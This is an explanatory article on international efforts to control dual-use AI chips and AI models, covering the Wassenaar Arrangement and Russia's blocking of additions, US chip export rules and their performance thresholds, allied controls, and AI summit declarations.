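# International talks on dual-use chips and AI: what has been tried, and why consensus has been so rare

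## What dual-use technology is and where states discuss it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. It can be a physical good, software or know-how. Governments restricted trade in dual-use items such as machine tools, encryption software and certain chemicals long before artificial intelligence became a concern. Since the 2010s, the hardest arguments have been about advanced chips and the AI systems that run on them. States have met repeatedly to agree on limits for one or the other, but they have seldom reached consensus, and the texts they did agree on have usually been weak.

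Governments regulate dual-use technology mainly through export controls, which legally require a government licence before an item, or access to it, is sent abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which follows the arms trade, describes dual-use controls as covering items designed for civilian purposes that can also help to develop, produce or use conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction. Governments list the controlled items and define each by technical thresholds, so a machine may need a licence when a slightly less precise version does not. Many listed items look harmless, such as certain rotary encoders, which measure how far a shaft has turned and were added in a recent EU update, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*.

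### One chip and one AI model

An AI chip, such as the MI308 sold by the US company AMD, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The same chips can train a translation program or a system that picks out vehicles in drone footage, using much the same arithmetic. Nobody can tell from the chip which use its buyer intends, so a government that wants to keep military computing power from a rival also restricts civilian uses. In December 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the company held US licences to ship certain MI308 chips to China and would pay the US government 15 percent if it shipped them, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Since 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the EU has required a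 licence for a wider range of data-centre chips, identified partly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power that makes no reference to military use.

Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that finds flaws in software, is a different sort of dual-use item because customers can use it without anyone shipping anything. R&D World reported that a preview version found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Defenders and attackers both need to find such flaws, whether to repair them or to break in.

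On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos or its sister model Fable. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all its customers to comply. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

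The law firm Mayer Brown considers the order novel on two counts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code, as controlled technology. It had also consistently held that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. The order's legal basis was partly the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, yet it applied to every foreign person in every country. The June order named two products of one company, whereas chips have an established place on control lists, with numerical specifications.

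### How AI chips are designed, made and sold

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips that other companies can buy. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Designers depend on specialised software, mostly from a few firms based mainly in the United States. Nvidia and AMD own no factories for these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to order. For the leading AI chips, this is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other firms near TSMC's level, and SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, trails all three.

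A foundry builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. Lithography, the step that largely determines how small the circuits can be, uses light to project a pattern onto the disc. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. American and Japanese firms supply many of the other chipmaking machines, which deposit material, etch it away and inspect what remains. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep up with it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

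Server makers build the finished chips into racks, and the largest buyers are cloud companies that rent out computing time. A customer abroad can therefore use an AI chip that never leaves the United States. It is doubtful that export rules cover this kind of use. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department the power to regulate it, which the law firm Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators think the department lacks that power now.

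The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold the steps in chip production that others cannot quickly replace, though China is spending heavily on substitutes. A control on AI chips needs the cooperation of these five and few others. No standing forum on dual-use technology consists of just these five, and Taiwan is missing from most of them because most states do not recognise it as a country.

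### Licences and the kinds of agreement behind them

A licence is a government's permission to export, with terms attached. National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026) describes the British versions. Any exporter who registers may use an open general licence to send lower-risk goods to lower-risk destinations. A standard individual licence covers one exporter, one recipient and specified items, and officials assess applications case by case. Exporting a controlled item without a valid licence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, although most cases end in a financial settlement.

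Only governments issue licences, so every international agreement on chips has to work through national law. How strictly an agreement binds a government depends on its form.

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. States discuss autonomous weapons under one such treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which prohibits or restricts weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate in their effects.

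An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on common control lists, which each member then writes into its own law. SIPRI counts four: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological items (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related dual-use items (1996). The WTO describes Wassenaar decisions as politically binding, and the regime has no formal means of enforcing them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Each member also makes the final decision on its own sales. Under Wassenaar's founding text, if one member reports refusing a licence, the others may still approve the same sale. A member that does so within three years of the refusal must inform the rest within 60 days.

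A declaration is a political statement that is not legally binding, and states choose whether to endorse it. The texts that AI summits produce are declarations.

A bilateral understanding may have even less in writing. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, each government published its own account, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes. The two sides' accounts of the leaders' November meeting differ in substance. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", while the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions. Outsiders cannot tell from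 these accounts exactly what either side has promised.

### Consensus, voting and endorsement

Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so one member can block it. Consensus is weaker than unanimous support because a delegation that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. A text that passes may therefore have few real supporters.

All decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement's governing body, the plenary, require consensus, according to the arrangement's website. A member can therefore keep an item off the common control list, and SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new entries, but a member cannot prevent another from controlling an item at home. According to NTI's profile, Wassenaar differs from its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, in having no veto over revisions of the lists. That is hard to reconcile with the consensus rule and the Russian vetoes,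 but it makes more sense if it refers to members' national controls.

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a text can pass even if some states object. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states, by the Red Cross's count, called for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The resolution could not bind the states that disagreed. In November the parties to the conventional weapons treaty, who decide by consensus, met in Geneva and failed to agree a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

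Opt-in endorsement is another way to keep an objector from blocking a text, because the host circulates it and each state chooses whether to sign. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed the outcome document on the day. Others signed later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, so the declaration places no commitments on them.

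### The recurring meetings

| Forum | First met | Participants | How it decides | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Consensus | Chips and chipmaking equipment, among many other goods |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 2017, after informal talks from 2014 | Open to the parties to the weapons convention, nearly 130 states | Consensus | AI |
| Summits on military AI (REAIM) | 2023 | 85 countries in 2026 | Opt-in endorsement | AI |
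| AI summits | 2023 | 28 countries and the EU endorsed the first declaration | Opt-in endorsement | AI |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2026 | 163 country delegations | No adopted text; the co-chairs write a summary | AI |
| US–China talks on AI | 2024 | 2 states | Both must agree | AI; chips come up in the parallel trade talks |

The Wassenaar Arrangement has grown from 33 founding states to 42, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), which the head of its secretariat delivered at a conference on the arms trade in August. China is not a member. According to SIPRI, China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled over members' concerns about its record on proliferation. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain and were later held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

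The UN dialogue is the newest of these meetings and the widest. All 193 UN member states may take part, and 163 sent delegations to the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. With so many states present, a chairs' summary is easier to produce than an agreed text because it doesn't need their consent, but it also doesn't commit them to anything. The US–China talks are the narrowest. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) lists the subjects that Bessent proposed for them, which are evaluating advanced models before release, preserving human control, and reporting serious incidents directly, but not chip exports.

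Throughout the table, states discuss chips and rules for AI in separate places. They discuss chips at Wassenaar, in bilateral bargaining and in groups such as Pax Silica. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, and it had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). States discuss rules for AI at the United Nations and at summits, where different states, and often different ministries, take part. When chips come up in the AI meetings, it is as something that poorer countries lack. The co-chairs' summary from Geneva, in the version on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, lists computing power among the divides that determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

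Two governments can keep chips and AI separate even when they meet directly. By the Chinese account, Xi and Trump pledged more cooperation on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Washington had tightened its curbs on Chinese access to AI technology days earlier (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Keeping the subjects separate makes it harder to trade concessions between them. A state that wants chips and a state that wants limits on military AI might have something to offer each other, but they rarely sit in a meeting with the authority to settle both.

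### Three kinds of outcome

"The talks failed" can describe very different results, and three need separate names.

A **blocked text** is a proposal that fails because a state objects, leaving the existing rules in place. Objections have blocked several proposed additions to Wassenaar's control lists.

All states can adopt a weak text because its drafters remove whatever an objector will not accept. At the Geneva conference of November 2026, some delegations refused the word "negotiate" and everyone settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The states now have two years of work ahead and no commitment that binding rules will result.

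A **stronger text adopted by some** keeps its content because willing states adopt it without the objectors. If the text is an export control, it is called a plurilateral control, which these states adopt in parallel outside a regime's consensus. A proposal can move from one category to another. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that after Russia blocked additions at Wassenaar in 2025, the EU and a growing number of states added items from those discussions to their own control lists.

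"Stronger" here means stronger than what every participant would have accepted, so a text in this category is not always strong. The EU's chip entries are legally binding. The A Coruña document also belongs to this category, because some states adopted it without the rest, but its 20 principles are not legally binding even on the states that signed.

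## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the blocked chip controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Western states set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom's members, 17 by the end and mostly NATO countries, kept common lists of goods they agreed not to sell to the Eastern bloc. Any member could veto another's request for an exception, so the United States could block a French company's sale of computers to a Soviet customer.

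CoCom worked because its members shared an adversary. They closed it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and two years later Russia and Ukraine were among the founders of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, describe this as a move away from using export controls against a particular group of enemies. Wassenaar's members committed to preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere in the world, and later added the aim of keeping them from terrorists.

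Under Wassenaar, each government decides on its own licences. A veto over individual sales did not suit the new group because it would have let Moscow stop an American or German export. The Western members also disagreed with one another about customers, which made them unlikely to give each other the power to refuse a sale. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar saw China as an important market and intended to serve it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (2026).

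In 2018 the Chinese foundry SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML. The machine was on Wassenaar's list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence, but the United States had no formal way to stop the Dutch government from granting one. The United States reportedly lobbied the Dutch government instead, and ASML never delivered the machine. Under CoCom's procedure, one American objection in the committee would have been enough to block such a sale to a Soviet buyer.

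Wassenaar's members kept a veto over what goes on the common lists. There are two, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to propulsion, and chips and the machines that make them come under electronics. The lists matter beyond the 42 members. Molnár, the head of the secretariat, told the arms trade conference in August 2026 that it holds regular talks with 45 other countries, and he called the lists a "public good" that any state may use. China has taken some of its own controls from them, including entries on drones. So when one member blocks an addition, the item is also missing from the lists that non-members copy.

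### From proposal to law

When a member wants to control a new type of chipmaking tool, its officials draft an entry with technical thresholds. These are hard to set, because an entry that is too broad requires licences for ordinary factory equipment, while one that is too narrow lets a manufacturer freely sell a slightly weaker model. The draft goes to the Experts Group, where technical specialists from member states consider, among other things, whether countries outside the Arrangement already make the tool and whether governments could control its export effectively. A tool that Chinese firms sell widely is a poor candidate, so China's progress weakens the case for some controls even though China is not a member.

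A second body, the General Working Group, deals with policy. Both groups prepare recommendations for the plenary, which meets once a year in Vienna, usually in early December. Between plenaries, members share information through contact points in Vienna, and licensing and enforcement officers hold an annual meeting, according to NTI, but neither channel can adopt a control.

A member can object at any of these levels. In the Experts Group, it may say that a threshold is unclear or a definition too broad, and it may be right. The group needs consensus to recommend anything, so the draft stalls for that year unless someone finds wording the objector accepts. An objection at the plenary also blocks the proposal until the next year. The proposing state can try again, but it can't call a vote, and the objector doesn't have to explain itself publicly. A delegation that opposes a control for political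 reasons can keep raising technical questions, and outsiders would struggle to tell these from sincere objections.

Agreement at the plenary does not bind exporters until members change their own laws. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December. EU officials discussed the resulting list changes in a Council working party on 27 January and 21 April 2026, according to documents collected in the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The European Commission adopted the new list on 14 September, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). The list took effect on 20 November, fifty weeks after the plenary. The previous round took about as long, from 5 December 2024 to 15 November 2025. Norway follows the EU list and changes its own rules only after the EU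 list takes effect.

The delay also applies when members loosen a control. In December 2025 they removed certain underwater vision and lighting systems from the list because these no longer had military significance. European manufacturers of those systems still needed export licences for most of another year.

A proposal made in spring 2024 that met no resistance would have bound EU exporters about a year and a half later, or two and a half years later if the experts had needed one more round. Either wait is longer than the roughly one year between new generations of Nvidia's AI chips.

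### What Russia has blocked, and how outsiders know

Wassenaar's proceedings are confidential. After each plenary the chair publishes a two-page statement of what members agreed, which leaves out proposals that failed. Outsiders have therefore had to use other evidence to work out what Russia has blocked since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that evidence is better for some items than for others.

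The evidence of blocking is most direct for quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia blocked US proposals to control certain quantum items, citing public remarks by Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls. His role put him in a position to know, but it also gave him an interest in how the failure was explained.

The best-known statement about chipmaking equipment is a prediction by the Dutch trade minister. In March 2023 she announced national controls on advanced chipmaking tools and said that the Netherlands would also propose them at Wassenaar, but that consensus was unlikely and Russia might block the proposal. According to National Law Review, a European Commission white paper of January 2024 referred to "reports" that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Most EU governments sit in the plenary and knew what had happened there,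 so the cautious wording probably owes more to confidentiality than to doubt.

The evidence on advanced chips came later. In May 2025 EU governments confirmed commitments to control certain items without a Wassenaar decision, and the EU's list for that year had separate entries for them, including quantum computers and very powerful chips. The Commission had proposed this method for items stalled at Wassenaar, so the EU-only entries are the closest thing to a public record of what failed there. They do not show who objected, and an item might be listed because its sponsors withdrew the proposal or expected it to fail. SIPRI is more definite and blames Russia for the failures of 2025. It also lists quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among the subjects members had discussed at Wassenaar before some adopted controls separately.

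Almost all of this account comes from governments that wanted the controls, or from researchers who talk to them. Russia's reasons are known mainly second-hand. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that Russia values its seat for the status and as a way to block proposals that might "harm its economic or security interests", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

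EU sanctions law gives Russia another possible motive for blocking new entries. The EU bans exports to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, with some exceptions, and it updates that list from Wassenaar's decisions. When Russia accepts a new Wassenaar entry, it in effect helps lengthen the list of goods it cannot buy from the EU. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Russia has let some new entries through.

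### What still passed

At their first plenary after the invasion, members adopted several new controls, including one on submarine motors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). They had not held a plenary since 2019 because of the pandemic.

Some of the later changes concerned chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports that members agreed on a new control that year on equipment for producing certain electronic components, which it does not name. In 2024 they clarified an entry on the coated wafers from which some chips are made, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The table also draws on the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

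| Plenary | Chair | New controls announced | Other changes announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ireland | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated entries on high-performance computers and some lasers |
| 2023 | India | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updated entries on high-performance electronics; clarified entries on sonar and encryption |
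| 2024 | Italy | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing | Clarified entries on chip substrates and directed energy weapons |
| 2025 | Japan | None | Updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites; removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights |

Wassenaar members added controls at each of the three plenaries that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the major additions failed in the fields where the United States and its allies most wanted them. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025), the law firm Akin's summary of the 2025 EU list, is therefore too sweeping in saying that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since 2022.

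The 2025 plenary looks different from the earlier ones because its chair announced updates, clarifications and removals but no new controls. The EU law that followed is consistent with this. According to National Law Review, the changes that came from the regimes relaxed several thresholds, especially for industrial lasers, and the clear tightenings it identifies came from the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong. Russia may not be the only reason the plenary added no controls. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, according to SIPRI, and American officials had drafted some of the most ambitious earlier proposals.

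South Korea took over the chair for 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth year, and the next plenary was due in Vienna that December. No public statement of the plenary's outcome has appeared.

### The countries kept waiting

A new member also needs the consent of all 42 existing ones. India was the last to join, in December 2017, about four years before Russia invaded Ukraine.

Montenegro began trying to join the Wassenaar Arrangement around 2015. Its government says that it has met all the formal conditions and that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The quotation is from a government document that Radio Free Europe reported on and The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) republished. The Russian embassy did not respond when Radio Free Europe asked whether and why Moscow was blocking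 the application. Montenegro joined NATO in 2017 over Russian objections, which would be a sufficient motive for Russia to block it.

Albania's case is less clear. The European Commission says that one participating country has blocked the completion of its accession, but has not named the country. Serbia, which is on much better terms with Moscow than Albania is, is also waiting, according to the military analyst Aleksandar Radić. If he is right, either Russia is blocking all the applicants or other members have their own objections. Cyprus's long-standing absence appears to have nothing to do with Moscow. It is the only EU state outside the Arrangement, and Turkey, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, is a member.

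Exclusion harms these countries less than it might seem. Radić notes that Montenegro already works in line with the Arrangement. But Montenegro has no say in drafting the lists, and membership is one of the tasks it must complete to join the EU. This gives Russia some influence over Montenegro's EU accession, even though Russia has no formal part in that process.

Sources disagree about whether China ever applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI reports that China's applications to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime stalled, but a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied" to Wassenaar. Nobody disputes that China applied to the missile regime in 2004 and did not get in, or that it held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, the last in 2008. The diplomat's version is more plausible. A 2015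 Saferworld report found that Chinese policy circles thought an application to Wassenaar unlikely until the missile regime had let China in, which would be odd if China had already applied.

Chinese officials have since become critics of the whole system. The foreign ministry has accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into a new CoCom. China and several developing states have argued at the United Nations that the regimes restrict peaceful trade. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its third resolution on cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, according to SIPRI.

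### Why the chip and quantum controls failed

Russian obstruction best explains why the quantum controls failed. Estevez said publicly that Russia was responsible, and a growing number of members then adopted controls on the same subjects separately, which shows they wanted them. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, has continued to tighten its lists.

Russia has been selective about what it blocks, however, and more so at Wassenaar than elsewhere. Brockmann and Héau found that in 2023 the members of the missile regime and of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a public statement for the second year running. Russia accepted so few states as chairs that Brazil chaired both groups at overlapping times. Wassenaar's members, by contrast, issued a statement every year from 2022 to 2025 and gave the chair to Italy, Japan and South Korea, all of which had joined sanctions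 against Russia. Russia seems to want a working Arrangement that does not add the items its opponents care most about.

Slow technical work also delayed new controls, mostly before the war. By the end of 2023, members had been discussing emerging technologies for several years, and the pandemic had kept them from holding a plenary between 2019 and late 2022. SIPRI says that negotiating an addition often takes a long time even without a Russian veto. Brockmann and Héau point out that members struggle to agree on an entry before advances in the technology make it partly outdated. For example, members were still rewriting their 2013 control on intrusion software in 2017. These delays help explain why quantum computers were not on the list when Russia invaded Ukraine, but not why entries that the EU considered ready for its own law in 2025 could not pass in Vienna, where members had already discussed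 the subjects at length.

The allies disagree mostly about AI chips. According to SIPRI, the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2018 both to hold back the Chinese military and to preserve its own technological lead. The second aim fits badly with the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose controls apply to every destination and whose members have agreed not to direct it against any state. European governments that would accept a general control on powerful chips may not endorse one designed to slow a particular competitor.

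It is hard to measure how much that reluctance mattered. EU governments accepted commitments on advanced chips only in May 2025, more than two years after Washington imposed its main chip controls on China. But EU law caused part of the delay. The Commission could add an item to the common list only if member states had accepted a commitment on it under a regime or a treaty, and until 2025 that had meant waiting for consensus. If Russia had left the Arrangement in 2022, the quantum controls would probably have passed within a year or two. The chip controls might also have passed, but later and with thresholds that caught fewer chips than the American ones.

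### Proposals to repair or replace the Arrangement

US and EU officials discussed Russia's place in Wassenaar, including the option of excluding it, at a January 2024 meeting of their joint trade and technology council. But removing a member requires consensus, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. CSIS also saw no sign that Russia would leave voluntarily, since a state that leaves gives up its veto.

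The other option was to carry on without Russia, which CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, had raised the idea of a new regime before a Senate committee in 2023, and researchers at CSIS had proposed one too. In a new group, the willing states could agree chip controls without Russia, but they would have to decide whom to invite. India and Mexico joined the existing regimes after years of suspecting them of keeping technology from poorer countries. A group of American allies formed with China in mind would revive that suspicion and give some substance to the Chinese complaint about a new CoCom. Brockmann and Héau observe that American critics of Wassenaar have tended to write much more about geopolitical competition and national security than about the international stability the Arrangement is supposed to protect. SIPRI takes the lack of support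 for a replacement as evidence that the existing regimes still do something useful.

A new regime would also need a leader. The United States was the obvious candidate in 2023, but by 2025 its officials were cutting back contacts with foreign governments on export controls.

Majority voting would end the veto while keeping Russia as a member. However, members could adopt it only by consensus, so Russia could block the change. Other members would have reasons to resist too. EU states hold 26 of the 42 seats, so under a simple majority they could settle the lists among themselves, which neither Washington nor New Delhi is likely to accept. A vote also could not oblige an outvoted member to apply a control, because the lists are only politically binding. This matters less for chips, because Russia makes few that others want to buy. The main benefit would be an agreed entry that EU law and non-members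 could adopt, whether or not Russia applied it.

SIPRI suggests that members reconsider bringing China closer to the regimes, in the hope that China would then align its export controls with the common lists. China makes many of the goods on those lists, so its participation would make them more effective. But as a member, China would have its own veto, which it would be most likely to use against chip controls. The United States and Japan may oppose admission in any case, and SIPRI concedes that the step would be very difficult at present.

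Governments still discuss thresholds in Vienna and, when Russia objects, adopt the controls separately. SIPRI warns that controls adopted outside the regimes bypass the shared evaluation of technology that members built up over decades.

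## Chip controls agreed or imposed outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published the main US chip controls on 7 October 2022 without waiting for an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States looked for partners afterwards. American officials conceded at the time that the controls would lose their effect if other supplier countries did not join. Much of what the allies have since done about chips outside the Arrangement began as a response to that problem.

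### The US rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The 2022 rule required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and BIS said it would normally refuse one. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories able to make advanced chips, and barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories without a licence.

Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only shipments from American ports would have missed them. BIS therefore used its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for products made abroad with certain American software or equipment. Every leading foundry uses such tools, so a Taiwanese firm needs Washington's permission to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China. The United States could impose this requirement without any ally's consent.

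The rule defined a controlled chip by how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data link of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left the calculating speed alone, and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the rule, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and dropped the test of the data link. Two measures took its place. One is total processing performance:

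**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second has the same TPP at both bit lengths. When TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

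Nvidia's published figures for the H100 come to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. This gives a TPP of 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, the same figure as in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The other measure is performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. Without a density test, a designer could split a powerful chip into four smaller ones, each under the TPP limit, and let the customer connect them. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same density as the whole chip.

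Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. BIS also set a lower category for somewhat weaker chips. It required licences for exports to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, and for exports to about 40 countries, to stop chips reaching China through them.

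### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

The 2022 rule barred American equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from selling to advanced Chinese factories, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still do so. Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose similar controls. In late January 2023 officials from the three countries reached an understanding, but they published no text, and Dutch and Japanese ministers would not discuss its contents.

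The terms the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to became visible only in their national rules. Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March and put them into effect on 23 July. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet machines. Neither country's rules named China. Dutch exporters needed a licence for any destination outside the EU, and Japan exempted 42 friendly countries from its strictest procedure.

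The two sets of rules did not fully match the American ones. ASML could still ship two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, without a Dutch licence. In October 2023 BIS claimed the power to license their shipment to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed American permission for exports that its own government did not control. The Netherlands took over the licensing in September 2024 and kept the restriction in place.

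Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. ASML attributed much of the rise to filling older orders, so stockpiling explains only part of it.

### Exemptions for countries with matching controls

In September 2024 BIS took a more general approach. It required licences worldwide for quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and certain other items on which Wassenaar talks had stalled, but created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS lists the qualifying countries for each item. A government gets onto the list by changing its own law, and neither Russia nor any other exporting country has a say.

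The exception rewarded countries for controls they already had more than it persuaded them to adopt new ones. Spain, France, Britain and Canada had all listed quantum computers before September 2024, after the long discussions in Vienna. The exception also did not cover the most powerful AI chips, for which BIS kept the power to decide.

BIS combined exemptions with pressure in its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, which extended American licensing to more chipmaking equipment made abroad. The rule exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and some thirty other countries because their governments had their own controls or were expected to adopt them. It did not exempt equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. South Korea and Taiwan are among the five places whose cooperation a chip control most needs.

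### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration went from denying chips to China to rationing them for most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers:

- Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy AI chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo remained barred.
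- Everyone else came under a national quota, set at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s per country. Small orders and approved data centres did not count against it.

The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving it to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that it also required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

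The rule drew objections from allies as well as rivals. Only ten of the 27 EU states were in the top tier, so Poland and Portugal faced quotas that Germany did not, even though goods move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission objected publicly on the day of the announcement. American chipmakers also objected. The US Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the quotas covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer goods, and would weaken American leadership (SIA, 2025).

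Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry, partners and allies had all been protesting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the rule from its regulations eighteen months after the announcement.

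### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

The Trump administration has preferred groups focused on supply. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and others joined later. Signatories promise to depend less on suppliers they do not trust. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no control list, so it does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale, but it may make export controls easier for members to discuss.

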